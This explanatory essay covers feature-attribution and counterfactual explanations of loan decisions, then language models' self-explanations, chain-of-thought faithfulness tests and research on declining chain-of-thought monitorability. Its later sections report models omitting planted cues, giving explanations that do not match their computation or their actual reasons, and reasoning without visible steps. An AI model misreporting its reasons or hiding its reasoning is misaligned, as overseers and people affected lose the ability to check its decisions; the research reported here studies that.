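A lender would name Ruth's debts as the main reason for refusing her if it compared her with everyone, but only her missing guarantor if it compared her with people who barely passed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies Shapley's rule to refusals in this way, using real applicants who passed as references, and acknowledges that the rule does not determine which of them to use. It also groups related inputs into blocks, which creates another problem for notices because a bad score for the revolving credit block does not show whether the balance was too high or the credit limit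 too low.

A reference can also be chosen to keep some features out of the explanation. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) suggests that a refused borrower may want a reference who matches them on everything they cannot change, since those features then get a score of zero. This is sensible when the borrower wants to know what to change to get the loan, but it would hide possible age discrimination from the 55-year-old borrower in Górski's example.

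Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley's rule divides a prediction in a way that meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof applies once someone has decided what counts as "missing", which includes choosing a reference.

Averages over a large reference group can also mislead. In a model of bicycle rentals that Merrick and Taly studied, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 rentals, but it had the largest effect of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Some of these effects were positive and others negative, so they mostly cancelled in the average.

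SHAP can also give a score to a feature that could not have affected the person's result. Suppose the lender counted guarantors only for applicants under 25, who make up half the population, and an older applicant has none. In some orders, SHAP adds the missing guarantor before the applicant's age, when the calculation still includes younger people, so the missing guarantor gets a score of about −1.9. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) treats such scores as a basic fault in SHAP and shows that LIME has it too. The score is defensible as part of a comparison with the whole population, but an applicant who reads it as advice will waste time looking for a guarantor.

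Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a value for every combination of features, so each added feature doubles the work, and the calculation is usually impractical beyond about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the copies have particular weights, so the Shapley values can be estimated from a sample of copies. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly and quickly.

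### When features go together

In Ruth's population the features were independent, which is rare in real data. Suppose the lender also records whether applicants pay into a workplace pension. Everyone with a steady job does, and nobody else does. The formula doesn't use this feature, but its SHAP score depends on how the software fills in missing values.

Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown values at random from the population, regardless of what is already known about the person. The pension then gets 0 and the other scores stay the same. Conditional SHAP, also called observational, fills them in from people who share the known values. Knowing that Ruth has a pension then reveals that she has a job, so the two features split the credit, about +9.2 each. The score for her debts also changes, from −17.5 to −18.3, because the information that she has a job now tends to come in earlier.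 Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way, but their practical methods could assume that features are independent, and under that assumption the methods are in effect interventional.

Interventional SHAP runs the model on descriptions of people who cannot exist, such as someone with a workplace pension and no job. This is harmless with the lender's formula, but a complex model has not been trained on such people, and its outputs for them may be meaningless. Conditional SHAP avoids these cases but needs an additional model of how the features are related. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers both problems serious. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends the interventional version on causal grounds. It distinguishes a person's true characteristics from the values entered into the algorithm, where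 changing one value does not alter the others.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores should depend on the purpose. For a refused loan they prefer interventional scores, because the applicant wants to know about the particular model used. They trained a linear model on Lending Club data, ranked each applicant's features by each type of score, and replaced the features one by one with the population average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear model the interventional score is by definition the effect of replacing a feature with its average. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes were relevant, they found more of the relevant genes with conditional scores, because credit also went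 to genes that carried similar information.

Conditional scores may help to expose a proxy such as postcode, because ethnicity could get a score even if the lender had removed it from the model. But because they split credit between correlated features, they can also make direct discrimination look smaller. Merrick and Taly describe a moving company whose hiring model recommends all men and no women, and where every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, conditional SHAP gives equal scores to his sex and his lifting ability, although the model ignores lifting. The interventional method gives all the credit to his sex. Someone investigating discrimination would need to know which method the employer had used.

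### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. If Ruth's three features could take any value between 0 and 1, the slopes at her position would be 30 for the job, 40 for low debts and 15 for a guarantor. Apart from their signs, LIME's scores approach these slopes as its neighbourhood shrinks. For an image, software can calculate the slope for every pixel and display larger slopes more brightly, which produces a saliency map. Gradient methods suit neural networks, but not decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps.

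Slopes describe only small changes. If the lender capped scores at 100, an applicant with all three advantages would have a slope of zero for each of them, because losing a little of any one would still leave the score at 100. Integrated gradients deal with this by following a straight path from a reference input x′, called the baseline, to the actual input x, and adding up the slopes along the way:

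IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the real case. As in SHAP, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for these two inputs. With the uncapped formula and the strongest applicant as the baseline, Ruth again gets 0, −40 and −15. With a baseline of all zeros, her only nonzero score is +30 for her job, so an explanation of her refusal would contain only a point in her favour. Her debts and missing guarantor score 0 because her values for them are also zero.

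All-zero baselines are common. In an image, zero usually means black, so a black pixel gets a score of zero even if the model relied on its darkness. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements between attribution methods on real models to choices such as the baseline, the path and the neighbourhood, and they want researchers to report these choices with every result.

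### Counterfactual explanations

A guarantor would raise Ruth from 50 points to 65, and the lender would approve the loan. Measured against the population, though, her missing guarantor scores −7.5 rather than −15, because half of the population has no guarantor either. A reader who saw that score might add 7.5 points to her 50 and wrongly conclude that a guarantor would bring her only to 57.5. Someone who wants to know what would have changed the decision needs a counterfactual explanation.

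Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 as a search for a small change that leads to a different outcome. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, who also prove limits on what explanations can reveal about complex models, define the search as

minimise ‖v‖ so that decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

where x is the applicant's data, v is the change and ‖v‖ is its size. They call the result a strong counterfactual if it really is the nearest input with another outcome, and a weak one if it merely has another outcome. Practical software often uses shortcuts and cannot guarantee that it has found the nearest.

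Ruth has two nearest counterfactuals. With low debts she would have scored 90, and with a guarantor she would have scored 65. Each requires one change and is a true statement about the model, of the kind that the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case. But if the letter contains only one, the lender has chosen what Ruth learns. The lender might prefer to mention the guarantor, who would reduce its risk, while Ruth might have found it easier to pay off her debts.

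To break the tie, the software needs a measure of distance, and there is no natural one. Suppose Ruth would have to repay €8,000 to count as having low debts. If the software measures debts in euros and guarantors in persons, the repayment is a change of 8,000 and adding a guarantor is a change of 1, so the guarantor is the nearer option. But if it measures debts in units of €10,000, the repayment is a change of 0.8 and becomes the nearer option. Developers can rescale features by how much they vary in the population, but that measures how unusual a change is, not how hard it would be for Ruth.

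The nearest change may also be impossible. Developers can forbid changes to features such as age and allow others, such as years of education, only to increase. But developers cannot know whether Ruth has a relative who is willing to guarantee a loan. If the letter offers several counterfactuals, she can choose among them using what she knows about her own life, although too many would make the letter hard to use.

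Even a feasible change can have side effects. The score of 90 depends on Ruth paying off her debts while everything else stays the same. If she paid them off by selling the car she needs to get to work and then lost her job, her score would fall to 40. The model contains no information about how one part of her life affects another, so the counterfactual is true of the formula but may be bad advice. Predicting what would happen if she followed it requires a causal account of how jobs, debts and other circumstances affect each other.

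Ruth could also improve her score without becoming more likely to repay, for example by moving her debts to a lender that does not report to the credit bureau. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes recourse as a change in both the decision and the true state of affairs, so that the bank grants the loan and the borrower repays it. A search that looks only for a different model outcome does not distinguish changes that make repayment more likely from those that only improve the score. If many applicants move their debts this way, the score stops predicting repayment, and the lender has a reason to change the model.

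Lenders retrain their models and move their cutoffs for other reasons too. If this lender raised its cutoff from 60 to 70 while Ruth was looking for a guarantor, her new score of 65 would no longer be enough. Low debts would still get her the loan, with 20 points to spare. When inputs vary continuously, the nearest counterfactual normally lies at the boundary between refusal and approval, so even a small change to the model can invalidate it. Freiesleben and colleagues point to research on recourse that remains valid after such changes, which usually requires a larger change from the applicant. A lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but giving an applicant a counterfactual does not in itself commit the lender to that.

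### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin followed LIME in 2018 with anchors, which are if-then rules. An anchor states conditions that the applicant meets and under which the model usually gives the same decision. Its precision is the share of people meeting the conditions who get that decision, and its coverage is the share of the whole population who meet them. In the population where each advantage is independently present in half the people, the main candidates for Ruth's refusal are these:

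| Rule: refused if the applicant has | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| a steady job | 25% | 50% |
| high debts | 75% | 50% |
| no guarantor | 75% | 50% |
| high debts and no guarantor | 100% | 25% |

If the lender requires perfect precision, the anchor is "high debts and no guarantor". It holds whether or not the applicant has a steady job, so Ruth can see that her job could not have changed the decision. Each of the two counterfactuals changes one of these conditions, and either change would have reversed the decision. If a precision of 75% is enough, "high debts" and "no guarantor" each qualify as an anchor alone. Each covers twice as many people as the combined anchor, and the lender again has to choose between them.

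For a real model, software has to estimate precision by testing the model on sampled cases, and the estimate depends on where those cases come from. Suppose only 2% of people with high debts have both a steady job and a guarantor. "High debts" alone would then have a precision of 98%. A lender that required at least 95% precision could give Ruth this shorter rule, and she would not learn from it that a guarantor would have been enough.

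## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

Suppose a loan officer gives Ruth's application to a language model instead of a scoring formula, and the model recommends refusing her. If the officer asks why, the model will write a sensible answer within seconds, perhaps that her debts leave too little room for the repayments. This is a self-explanation, a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer. LIME, anchors and searches for counterfactuals all run a model on altered applications to find out how it treats them, but a self-explanation involves no such test.

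### How a model produces a self-explanation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it processes all the text so far, called the context, and computes which tokens are likely to come next. When the officer asks for reasons, the software adds the question to a context that already contains the application and the recommendation, and the model continues from there. Sarkar (2024) points out in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that this is just another run of the same model. Training has made the model good at writing text that fits its context, so it gives the kind of reason people usually give for refusing a loan. Nothing in the procedure checks that reason against the computation that produced the recommendation.

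Sarkar concludes that a language model's explanation of its own answer cannot reflect the computation that produced the answer, because the model has no record of that computation. He calls these explanations "exoplanations", since they come from outside the process they seem to explain. His conclusion is probably too strong. The same parameters produce both the answer and the explanation, and in the usual design a model that is writing an explanation can reuse intermediate results from its earlier processing of the input. Some information about how it arrived at the answer could therefore end up in the explanation, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

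Sarkar gives the cautionary example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that they were and that they could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. ChatGPT produced this reply by the same process that had produced the cases, so it added no evidence that they existed.

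He still sees a use for these texts, as long as nobody mistakes them for reports of how the model works. If the model writes that Ruth's debts exceed her yearly income, the officer can check this against the application and consider whether it is a good reason to refuse her. The text then serves as the kind of justification Górski wants from banks.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Developers can also have a model write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this as distinct from free-text explanation because the reasoning comes before the prediction.

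The order matters because every token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next one. Suppose the model receives the lender's formula and Ruth's data. If it writes "refuse" and then adds that her score is 50, that sentence cannot have contributed to the refusal. If it writes the 50 first, it can use the number in the decision, much as a person uses a subtotal on scratch paper. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation as well as an account of it, so it is not purely post-hoc.

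The chain of thought a model writes may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or reworded them, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted error, the written reasoning probably mattered little. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that how much the answers depended on the text varied substantially from task to task.

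Written reasoning that helps produce an answer can still be incomplete. A model might write that Ruth's debts look worrying and refuse her for that reason, when it would have rated the same debts acceptable under a different surname. The written step would be a real cause of the refusal, but the explanation would omit the effect of her surname.

Many recent systems are reasoning models, which developers have trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before the final answer. Users mainly read the final answer, which may contain its own short explanation, so what they learn can be quite different from what the chain of thought reveals.

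### Testing with a planted cue

Researchers rarely know the true causes of a language model's answer, so they add one themselves. They ask a question, ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. If the cue caused the switch, a faithful explanation should mention the cue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to Young, their cues included answers attributed to an authority and worked examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention the cues in their chains of thought.

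In 2025 researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models. They added six types of cue to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

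Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a cue and then with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong option. One cue, which only moved that option to the top of the list, changed too few answers to be useful. With the other five, the models switched to the wrong option 10,276 times. Young used two methods to measure how often the chain of thought acknowledged the cue in these cases.

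| Cue | What the model read | Acknowledged, by a single judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | It had chosen this option in a previous conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag attached to the question names this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading system | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
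| Leaked answers | Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The single judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning relied on the cue or only mentioned it. By this measure, the overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The other method searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The overall rate by this method was 82.6%.

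The results of the two methods differ most when the cue is a professor's opinion, probably because the models often mentioned the opinion and then presented the answer as their own conclusion. This would count as disclosure for a reader who only wants to know that the cue was present, but not for one who wants to know why the model chose the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by the first method and first by the second, although Young considers the ranking of the models stable across the two.

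The wording of the cues also affects the scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Chance may also have affected the results, because Young ran each version of a question only once. Some models may have switched answers for reasons unrelated to the cue, leaving no influence to acknowledge. This would matter most for weak cues such as the supposed earlier answer, where models switched answers in only 650 of 5,976 attempts.

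Using keywords alone, Young also found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but the models had been told to select one option, and an answer that is little more than a letter has no room for an acknowledgement. Either way, anyone who saw only the final answers would have missed most of the evidence about the cues. A refused applicant is more likely to receive something like the final answer than the chain of thought.

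### How a model adds 36 and 59

The cue test compares a model's answers without examining the computation that produces them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) used mechanistic interpretability to compare a self-explanation with the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

When the model added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one path in its computation estimated the sum roughly while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

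That explanation is plausible, and following it gives the right sum, but it does not describe what the model did. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, and separately learned to do arithmetic by developing whatever internal method worked. A self-explanation can be unfaithful because training never connected the description to the process, even when there is no bias to hide and no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

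The same researchers also found a chain of thought that matched the model's computation. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, they identified an internal step corresponding to the square root of 64, a step that also appeared in its written reasoning. When the model was asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it to produce the intermediate steps.

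Like other mechanistic methods, this method only approximates the model, and it captures a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. The failure to find a cosine calculation is therefore weaker evidence than the addition example, where the researchers identified what the model did instead. They also needed several hours to understand how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words, so the method is impractical for checking every explanation of a loan decision.

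### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model diagnoses heart disease and its explanation gives the patient's age as the deciding factor, the observer should expect a different answer more often for a younger patient.

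The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Most of the questions described a person from a standard dataset and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had diabetes, an employee would leave or someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One set contained moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. An observer, also a language model, then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without.

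The researchers expressed the benefit as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the observers' average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, which closed about 35% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, based on 7,000 pairs of cases and five observers. The smallest model had the lowest share, but Gemma 3 4B, which is also small, had the highest, and size made no clear difference among the commercial models. The researchers reached the same conclusion when the observers read chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users.

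To check whether any sensible explanation would help an observer, whoever wrote it, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The substitutes helped nearly as much. For the GPT-5 family the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, and in the other families the difference was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasoning that capable models have in common. But the models' own explanations helped more in every family, which is evidence against Sarkar's view that such explanations cannot contain anything about the process behind the answer.

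The benefit also depends on the observer. Without explanations, the observers too often expected the answer to change when it did not, and explanations corrected much of this error. The two strongest observers improved by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. A person who already predicts the model well may learn less from its explanations than the average figures suggest.

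In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

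Explanations improved predictions least for the moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for the diabetes questions. For Gemma 3 12B, they made predictions about the dilemmas substantially worse. The researchers found little sign that explanations generally concealed the use of protected characteristics. In the income questions, changes in education or occupation were more likely to produce a misleading explanation, while changes in race, sex or age made no difference. Random variation in the models' answers explained only a minority of the failures in the two models the researchers checked.

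### Why both results can be true

The cue test and the prediction test use different cases. Suppose a language model decides loan applications based on jobs and debts, except in 5% of cases, where the applicant's postcode determines the outcome. Its explanations mention only jobs and debts. An observer who predicts 75% of decisions correctly without the explanations might reach 95% with them, which would eliminate 80% of the observer's errors. A researcher who examined only the cases decided by postcode would find a disclosure rate of zero. Both figures would be correct, but the 5% would include the applicants with the best grounds for a complaint.

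The prediction test can detect an omission only if the omitted factor varies between the two cases. It detected GPT-5.2's omission in the traffic dilemma because the victims' sexes changed. It would have missed a professor's opinion that appeared in both versions or in neither. Cue tests cover only the factor that the researcher planted, so a model that mentions the cue may still leave out something else.

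Mayne and colleagues also object that cue tests work only while models fall for the cues. As models improve, there may be too few switched answers to study. That had not yet happened with the open-weight models in Young's test, which switched to the suggested wrong answer in 20% to 45% of attempts on average. The prediction test avoids this problem because answers should change when relevant facts do. But the researchers acknowledge that it measures average performance in a setting where the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and may not give enough assurance where a single failure could be serious.

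In the addition example, an observer who believed the schoolbook explanation would correctly predict the model's answers to other easy sums, because both methods give the right result. The explanation fits the model's behaviour but does not describe its computation. An explanation that predicts behaviour may be enough for Ruth if she wants to know whether paying off her debts would get her the loan. If she suspects discrimination, she needs to know whether the explanation of her own case has left anything out, and she cannot learn this from an average gain over thousands of other cases.

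### How much reasoning is still visible

A chain of thought is most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer, and recent models need it less. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

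One of their measures is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Because these results cover only what models can do without writing, they do not prove that written reasoning has no effect on the answer when models do produce it. But they make it harder to assume that a written step was necessary. Such a student could work out Ruth's score from the lender's formula in well under six minutes, so even some earlier models might not have needed to write down the 50.

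In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes in model design also improve this kind of reasoning. Since developers pursue better text prediction anyway, the researchers expect chains of thought to become less useful for oversight as models become more capable. They describe their measures as imperfect proxies.

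Developers may be able to counteract part of this trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model to include as much information about its output as possible in its chain of thought. On three benchmarks, this made it easier to predict safety-related behaviour from the reasoning, including for models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded beforehand. The method rewards text that is informative about the output, which is closer to what Mayne and colleagues measured than to a faithful account of the computation, so a model trained this way could still describe steps it did not perform, such as carrying the 1.

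## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

We can check an explanation of Ruth's refusal against the lender's formula, but nobody has a list of the true reasons behind a large neural network's prediction. If we had one, we would not need a post-hoc explanation. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, supports these methods as scientific tools but concedes that a true explanation is rarely available for comparison, and that researchers still debate whether one exists. Even a known formula may not provide a single true explanation, since SHAP can correctly score Ruth's steady job as +17.5 or 0, depending on the reference.

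Researchers test faithfulness indirectly by measuring something they expect to correlate with it, such as how much the output changes when they alter the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the expected correlation holds for the model being tested.

### Removing inputs

DeYoung and colleagues defined two widely used measures in 2020, for explanations that pick out words in a text:

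comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here x is the whole input, R is the part the explanation picks out, and s is the score the model gives to its original answer. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, which means the model needed the words in R, and low sufficiency, which means those words alone are enough to keep the score up. If an explanation gives every part of the input a number, testers usually take the few highest-ranked parts as R.

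Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has been bankrupt or has no income, and both are true of one applicant. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy has perfect sufficiency, since the bankruptcy alone leads to refusal, but zero comprehensiveness, since without it the lender would still refuse the applicant for lack of income.

A credit model usually needs a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing its value with another, and the altered application may not match any real person. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that also receives a new entry recording whether the lender has a guarantor's signature. The lender has a signature for every applicant with a guarantor and for no one else. The network gives all applicants who fit this pattern the same score as the formula. Omar has a steady job, low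 debts and a guarantor, so he scores 105. A tester changes his application in several ways.

| Change | Could such an applicant exist? | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor and signature both removed | yes | 90 | 15 |
| Low debts changed to high | yes | 65 | 40 |
| Steady job removed | yes | 55 | 50 |
| Signature removed, guarantor kept | no | 45 | 60 |

The training data included no applicants with a guarantor but no signature, so the network's output for that combination, 45, is arbitrary. An explanation that ranked the signature first would get the best comprehensiveness score, although real applicants who lack both guarantor and signature score only 15 points less than Omar. The 60-point drop is real, and a developer worried about incomplete records might want to know about it, but it is a poor explanation of why Omar got his loan. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation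 Changes Local Explanations* that LIME and SHAP also run the model on unnatural inputs. A removal test can therefore have the same fault as the explanation it is meant to check.

Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester deletes the highest-ranked inputs from every example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because of the retraining, the reduced examples are not unfamiliar to the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, notes that many popular methods did no better than random rankings under this test, and that the order of the methods varied between datasets.

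But ROAR measures which inputs a retrained model needs, and the original model may have used different ones. If the tester deleted the guarantor entry from all the lender's records, a retrained network could use the signature instead and lose no accuracy. An explanation that correctly identified the guarantor entry as an input to the original network would then look worthless.

### Randomising the model

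Researchers had often judged saliency maps by how good they looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that this could be misleading. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. If a map stayed the same, it could not depend on what the network had learned.

When researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random values, maps of plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight regions of the image. Two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. The researchers also shuffled the labels of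 the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have taken this map for a sensible explanation.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the researchers included the plus and minus signs when they compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained recognisable after they had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which leaves the image visible in the map. But the randomisation scrambled the signs, and when the comparison included them, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once.

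Failing the test is weaker evidence against a method than it seemed in 2018. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model, giving the signs in integrated gradients as one example. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends on how the tester randomises the weights. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), it also depends on the task, and Guided Backpropagation passes on images designed for the purpose. Passing was never strong evidence for a method, because one that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass.

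### Planting a known rule

*Revisiting Sanity Checks* used images that contained more than one object, such as a shape and a digit. The researchers trained one model to label the images by the shape and another by the digit, so they knew which object each saliency map should highlight. The methods they tried highlighted the right one. Tests that plant a cue in a language model's question use the same idea.

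Planting a rule in a model gives testers a known correct explanation to check against, but only for a model built to follow a simple rule. A method that can find a digit in an image may still fail on a credit model that combines hundreds of features. The tester must also make sure that the model learned the planted rule. If every 7 in the training images had appeared beside a triangle, the model might have learned to look for triangles instead of digits, and a map that correctly highlighted the triangle would seem wrong.

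*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests explanations without planted rules by comparing models that are about equally accurate. One of its checks takes pairs of models whose explanations name different top features and tests whether the models' sensitivity to those features differs accordingly. On wine-quality data, LIME named the same top feature for all 27 models on nearly every input. LIME got a perfect score because there were almost no pairs to compare, and the paper does not count this as validation.

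### When methods disagree

Comparing explanation methods with one another may not show whether an explanation matches the model, because the methods can disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen them disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values measure different things. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

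The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Two of LIME's explanations of Ruth's score illustrate them. With the narrow neighbourhood, LIME gave −38 for her debts, +32 for her job and −15 for the missing guarantor. With equal weights, it gave −30, +40 and −15. The first four measures in the table use the top two features, and the others use all three.

| Measure | What it captures | Ruth |
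|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features found in both lists | 100% |
| Rank agreement | Share also in the same position | 0% |
| Sign agreement | Share found in both lists with the same sign | 100% |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0% |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 67% |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

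Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that samples combinations of features) and four gradient methods. Their data covered 4,937 American defendants scored by COMPAS, 1,000 German loan applicants, news texts and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some people. The methods disagreed more on the loan applicants, perhaps because that dataset has 20 features instead of 7. For the news texts, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

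In a second study, 25 other participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations for the same defendant and chose which to rely on. Common reasons were that one method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition favors explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they match the model. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring fidelity. Both groups were small, and the researchers recruited the first through companies' explainability teams and mailing lists, so the percentages may not hold for other users.

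Disagreement between two methods does not prove that either is wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is informative only if both methods are meant to compute the same quantity. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both report slopes, consistently agreed, as did integrated gradients and a method that multiplies each slope by the input value. But methods that report slopes disagreed with methods that multiply them. Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that both methods explain the same output in the same units, such as pixels or patches, and then comparing settings such as how each fills in missing values. They attribute a disagreement to a fault in the method itself when the method gives different answers on different runs with the same settings.

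### Running the same method twice

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that SHAP can rank a different feature first when it is rerun on the same model and the same person. They ran it five times, drawing a new reference sample of 100 records each time. For a neural network tested on part of a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. Results were much more stable for the same type of network on two smaller datasets, where the most common top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs.

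The usual distance between two sets of scores was small even when the order of the features changed, because a tiny shift can reorder features with similar scores. Explanations could also be unstable when the model's prediction was confident. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random sample with a summary of typical records, repeated runs agreed much better with one another, but the explanations were often less accurate, meaning further from the result with the full reference data. For one decision tree, 89% of explanations differed from that result in their top three features by more than the researchers' threshold, compared with 6% for random samples.

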